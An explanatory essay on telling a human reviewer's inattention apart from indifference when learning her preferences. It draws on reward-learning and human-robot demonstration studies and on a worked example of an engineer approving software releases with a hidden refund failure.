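$$I = H(g) - \mathbb{E}_a\big[H(g \mid a)\big].$$

Showing her the failure has an expected gain of 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1, compared with about 0.003 bits for another evening with the green page.

Sometimes no question can separate ignorance from preference until the environment changes, for example when the page never shows refund failures. *CRED* (2026), a method for teaching robots from people's preferences, therefore designs the environment as well as the question.

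### When two holds are not independent

The figure of 0.99 is based on the assumption that her two holds are independent given her goal. This assumption fails if she sees the same version twice and remembers her answer, if the company has frozen all releases that week, or if she realises that somebody is testing her.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineer who wants speed would notice the test and hold everything until it ended. The probability that the engineer prefers safety is then 0.82 after one hold and 0.88 after two. A third hold adds nothing, because an engineer who is pretending would hold that version as well. It would be better to use different versions, weeks apart, mixed in with her ordinary work.

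She could also have overlooked a visible failure or misunderstood it. Three changes to the page would separate these explanations from indifference.

| Why she approved | Red mark on row 40 | Red mark at the top | Red mark at the top, with a note that a real refund failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page hid the failure | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| She overlooks row 40 | Approve | Hold | Hold |
| She thinks the refund test gives false alarms | Approve | Approve | Hold |
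| She does not mind broken refunds | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The company should make the changes in this order, since an engineer who has read the note will know what to look for on row 40. It should also repeat each change, because a single mistake can make one row of the table look like another.

### Asking and watching

The company has other ways to find out what she knew and wanted, each with its own typical error.

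| Method | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Change the page | Somebody has to prepare test versions and keep them away from customers | She notices the test, or reacts to the prominence of the warning |
| Ask what she saw | A minute of her time | She forgets, or works out afterwards what she must have seen |
| Ask for her reasons | Several minutes | She gives a plausible reason that did not affect her decision |
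| Record which files she opens | Little money, some privacy | She opens a file without reading it, or hears the news from a colleague |
| Record her gaze | Equipment and more privacy | She looks at a failure without noticing it |
| Ask for targeted demonstrations | The most work for her | She attends to what the request names and neglects the rest |

File and gaze records are better at ruling knowledge out than at establishing it. If she never opened the full log, she did not read about the failure there. But even if she looked at row 40, she may have missed the failure, as the radiologists missed the gorilla.

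Asking her what she saw is safer than asking why she approved. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour, but *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that they also thought people know what they are attending to. It adds that people are especially likely to give wrong reasons when the real influence was subtle, surprising or long ago. The company should therefore ask her the same evening. It should also ask about several tests, because she would learn to check refunds if asked about them every night.

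People may know their reasons better than Nisbett and Wilson believed. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Some participants had used only one attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

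Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an outside observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers did worse than the participants, so the participants were probably not just inferring their reasons from their own choices. Participants were less reliable about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had taken the shortcut of considering only one.

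This is encouraging for a company that wants to ask the engineer how much she cares about refunds. It is less helpful for finding a blind spot, because the participants had all nine attributes on the screen and little reason to make themselves look good. An engineer who has just let a fault through has more reason to do so. She also cannot mention a result she never saw, a limit that also applies to the notes developers might use for training.

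### Asking for the missing demonstrations

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu study a robot arm that learns from people to carry a cup of coffee across a table. A person might always keep the cup upright but pass a laptop at widely varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. The researchers allow for both by giving each feature of the task its own $\beta$:

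$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

Here $\xi$ is a movement of the arm, and $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the total of feature $i$, such as distance to the laptop, along that movement. The weight $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about the feature, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention she paid to it. As with the engineer's doubt and her dislike of broken refunds, only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects behaviour, so inattention and indifference produce the same demonstrations.

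The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, because people who control a feature tend to keep it steady. How much variation counts as a lot depends on the feature, so the researchers compare the recorded variation with that of simulated movements that pursue the feature and simulated movements that ignore it. A language model first removes features that it classifies as irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. When it fits the reward, it relies on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for the rest.

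Twelve people tried this on a real robot arm, which they guided by hand. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform what it had learned, and after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. Each condition had two tasks, with three demonstrations per task.

Naming the feature improved the learned behaviour by a small but statistically significant 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test movements. The behaviour got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot.

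The benefit of naming the feature also depended on treating old and new demonstrations separately. When Merker and colleagues pooled them, naming the feature gave a change of −0.017, no better than the other conditions. When they treated the demonstrations separately in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. However, in the two conditions that didn't name a feature, they would have been guessing what people had attended to.

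As a side effect, the request made people less consistent about the features it left out, and they did not report a lower workload. Five participants preferred to hear the feature named, five preferred to watch the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

The researchers had told every participant that all four objectives mattered, and the robot always named the right feature. The study therefore tested whether a request can redirect somebody's attention, but not whether the method distinguishes inattentive people from indifferent ones, because it included no indifferent people. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters at all, which would also be the sensible first question for the engineer.

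In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu replaced the extra demonstrations with a choice between two movements, which takes less effort. The robot discards what it inferred about the neglected features, keeps what it inferred about the well-demonstrated ones, and chooses the pair of movements with the highest expected information gain. The standard method starts from everything inferred from the demonstrations, including the errors, and must use its first questions to correct them. In simulation, the new method beat it by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the corrected starting point and an instruction about what to compare each helped, and they worked better together.

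The method starts out nearly certain that the features the language model dismissed do not matter. Once the robot has told people what to compare, it also ignores those features when interpreting their answers, so no answer can correct a mistake by the language model.

### Showing and doing

An engineer who is asked for demonstrations knows that somebody will learn from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in *Showing versus Doing* that people act differently when they mean to teach. Their example is somebody cooking chicken, who might wash her hands with exaggerated care if a beginner were watching.

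Their model begins with an observer who sees a path $j$ and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward $R$, assuming that the person is just doing the task. A teacher anticipates this inference and favours paths that lead the observer to the right answer:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}.$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how strongly she favours them. Suppose two paths lead to goal X, and somebody who only wants to get there takes each half the time. Somebody heading for goal Y takes the first path 50% of the time and the second 10% of the time. If the observer initially considers both goals equally likely, seeing the first path taken leaves the probability of X at 50%, and seeing the second taken raises it to 83%. A teacher with $\alpha = 1$ therefore takes the second path about 62% of the time, and one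 with a higher $\alpha$ takes it more often.

In the first experiment, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, those with the partner-based bonus arrived by the more informative route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for those rewarded for reaching the goal.

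A second experiment, also with 60 people, used coloured tiles that were either safe or took away points. People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing it made detours across safe colours, stayed on them when plain tiles were available, and sometimes looped back and forth. A standard IRL algorithm still learned the rewards better from the people showing the task, even though it assumed that everybody was just doing it.

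An analyst can probably learn more about what the engineer wants from her deliberate demonstrations, and more about what she notices from her ordinary evenings. If she knows her decisions will train a model, she may open every log and hold back a version over a trivial fault to make a point. An analyst who took this for her normal routine would overestimate how closely she usually checks and how much she dislikes small faults.

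### A test in which the false belief is known

The company should test these inferences on people whose beliefs it already knows before relying on any of them. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) describes such a test in the video game Minecraft. Teams of three searched a collapsed office building for victims and could leave numbered markers near the rooms. For two players, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victims here". The third player's instructions swapped these meanings, and nobody told the players that their instructions might differ.

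The researchers therefore knew which player had the false belief. They tested whether a program could infer this from the victims that appeared in each player's view and the markers each player placed. For example, placing marker 1 next to a victim suggested that the player had received the swapped instructions. Across 52 missions, the program picked the right player 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

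On 12 further missions that human observers also judged, the program was right 41% of the time and the observers 33%, a difference of only one answer. Soares and colleagues correctly describe the program as comparable to human observers, but the observers did no better than chance on these missions.

The program did badly when players rarely used markers or invented their own meanings for them. One player, for example, used marker 2 for rooms with rubble to clear. The program also assumed that players noticed every victim in view, which Soares and colleagues give as another possible source of error. Finally, the program was given the information that exactly one player had the swapped instructions, which a company wouldn't have about its staff.

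A company could copy the design with a practice release page. It would tell some reviewers that a grey mark means "skipped" and others that it means "passed", then check whether its analysis could identify which reviewers were told which meaning. If the analysis fails when the company already knows the answer, the company has little reason to trust its conclusions about the real release page.

### When no explanation fits

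All the tests so far choose between explanations on a list, and the true one may be missing from it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, check for this by inferring $\beta$ along with the goal $\theta$:

$$P(\theta, \beta \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta)\, P(\theta, \beta).$$

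Fixing the length of $\theta$ makes the values of $\beta$ for different goals comparable. A goal that explains the demonstration well gets a high $\beta$. If every goal gets a low $\beta$, the person looks erratic under every goal on the list, and the list of goals is probably incomplete.

Suppose the company considers only two goals, speed and safety, and both predict that the engineer will approve versions with no faults. She holds ten of the next twenty such versions, so the best-fitting $\beta$ is 0 for both goals. She may have a reason that nobody thought of, such as a dispute over a software licence, or she may be choosing at random. The company cannot tell which from a low $\beta$.

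Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm away from a laptop, a goal on the robot's list. $\beta$ was high for the right goal in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When the researchers asked people to keep the arm away from their own bodies, a goal not on the list, $\beta$ was low for every goal.

The check failed for some demonstrations that began from a different position. Several people who were keeping the robot away from their own bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that their goal was to avoid the laptop. Similarly, if the versions with licence disputes also tend to have failed refund tests, the company will conclude that the engineer cares about refunds. A longer list of goals makes such coincidences more likely, and Bobu and colleagues think only more, and more varied, human input can solve the problem.

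How a robot should respond to a failed check depends on its job. A robot working with somebody could stop and ask what she meant. One that people occasionally push while it does its own task could ignore any push it cannot explain.

### Acting while the answer is uncertain

Sometimes the model has to act before the company has settled what she wants. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all rewards that fit the evidence and choosing the option $x$ with the smallest worst-case loss:

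$$x^* = \arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x).$$

The worst-case loss of $x^*$ also measures how uninformative the evidence is for this decision. If that loss is too large, the company has to collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

In their toy example, an algorithm estimates how much Alice prefers one way of driving to another. The true value is 0.39, but the evidence is consistent with anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the evidence, so their estimate could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

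Suppose the model has found a failed refund test in the log and must decide what to do with the version. As before, an on-time release is worth 1, and broken refunds subtract 4 if the engineer wants safety and nothing if she wants speed. Asking her a question subtracts 0.2, and the model then does what she says. The table gives the average loss relative to the best action for each goal, using the earlier probabilities for her answers.

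| Model's choice | She wants speed | She wants safety | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask, and show her the failed test | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask, and show her only the green page | 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Asking with the failed test in view has the smallest worst-case loss. While the two goals are about equally likely, it also has the smallest expected loss, at 0.40 compared with 0.51 for holding. After she has held one version with a visible failure, the probability that her goal is safety is 0.90, and holding without asking has an expected loss of 0.10, compared with 0.48 for asking. The worst-case rule would still have the model ask, because it ignores probabilities and speed is still possible. Lazzati and Metelli use that rule because they assume that no probabilities are available. A company that has reasonable ones would do better to use them,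 because otherwise its model will keep interrupting her with questions she has already mostly answered.

Both calculations assume that her true goal is on the list. They also show why deferring to her is not enough. If the model asks for her approval and shows her only the green page, she will probably approve for the same reason she did the first time. In the worst case, that is almost as bad as releasing the version without asking.
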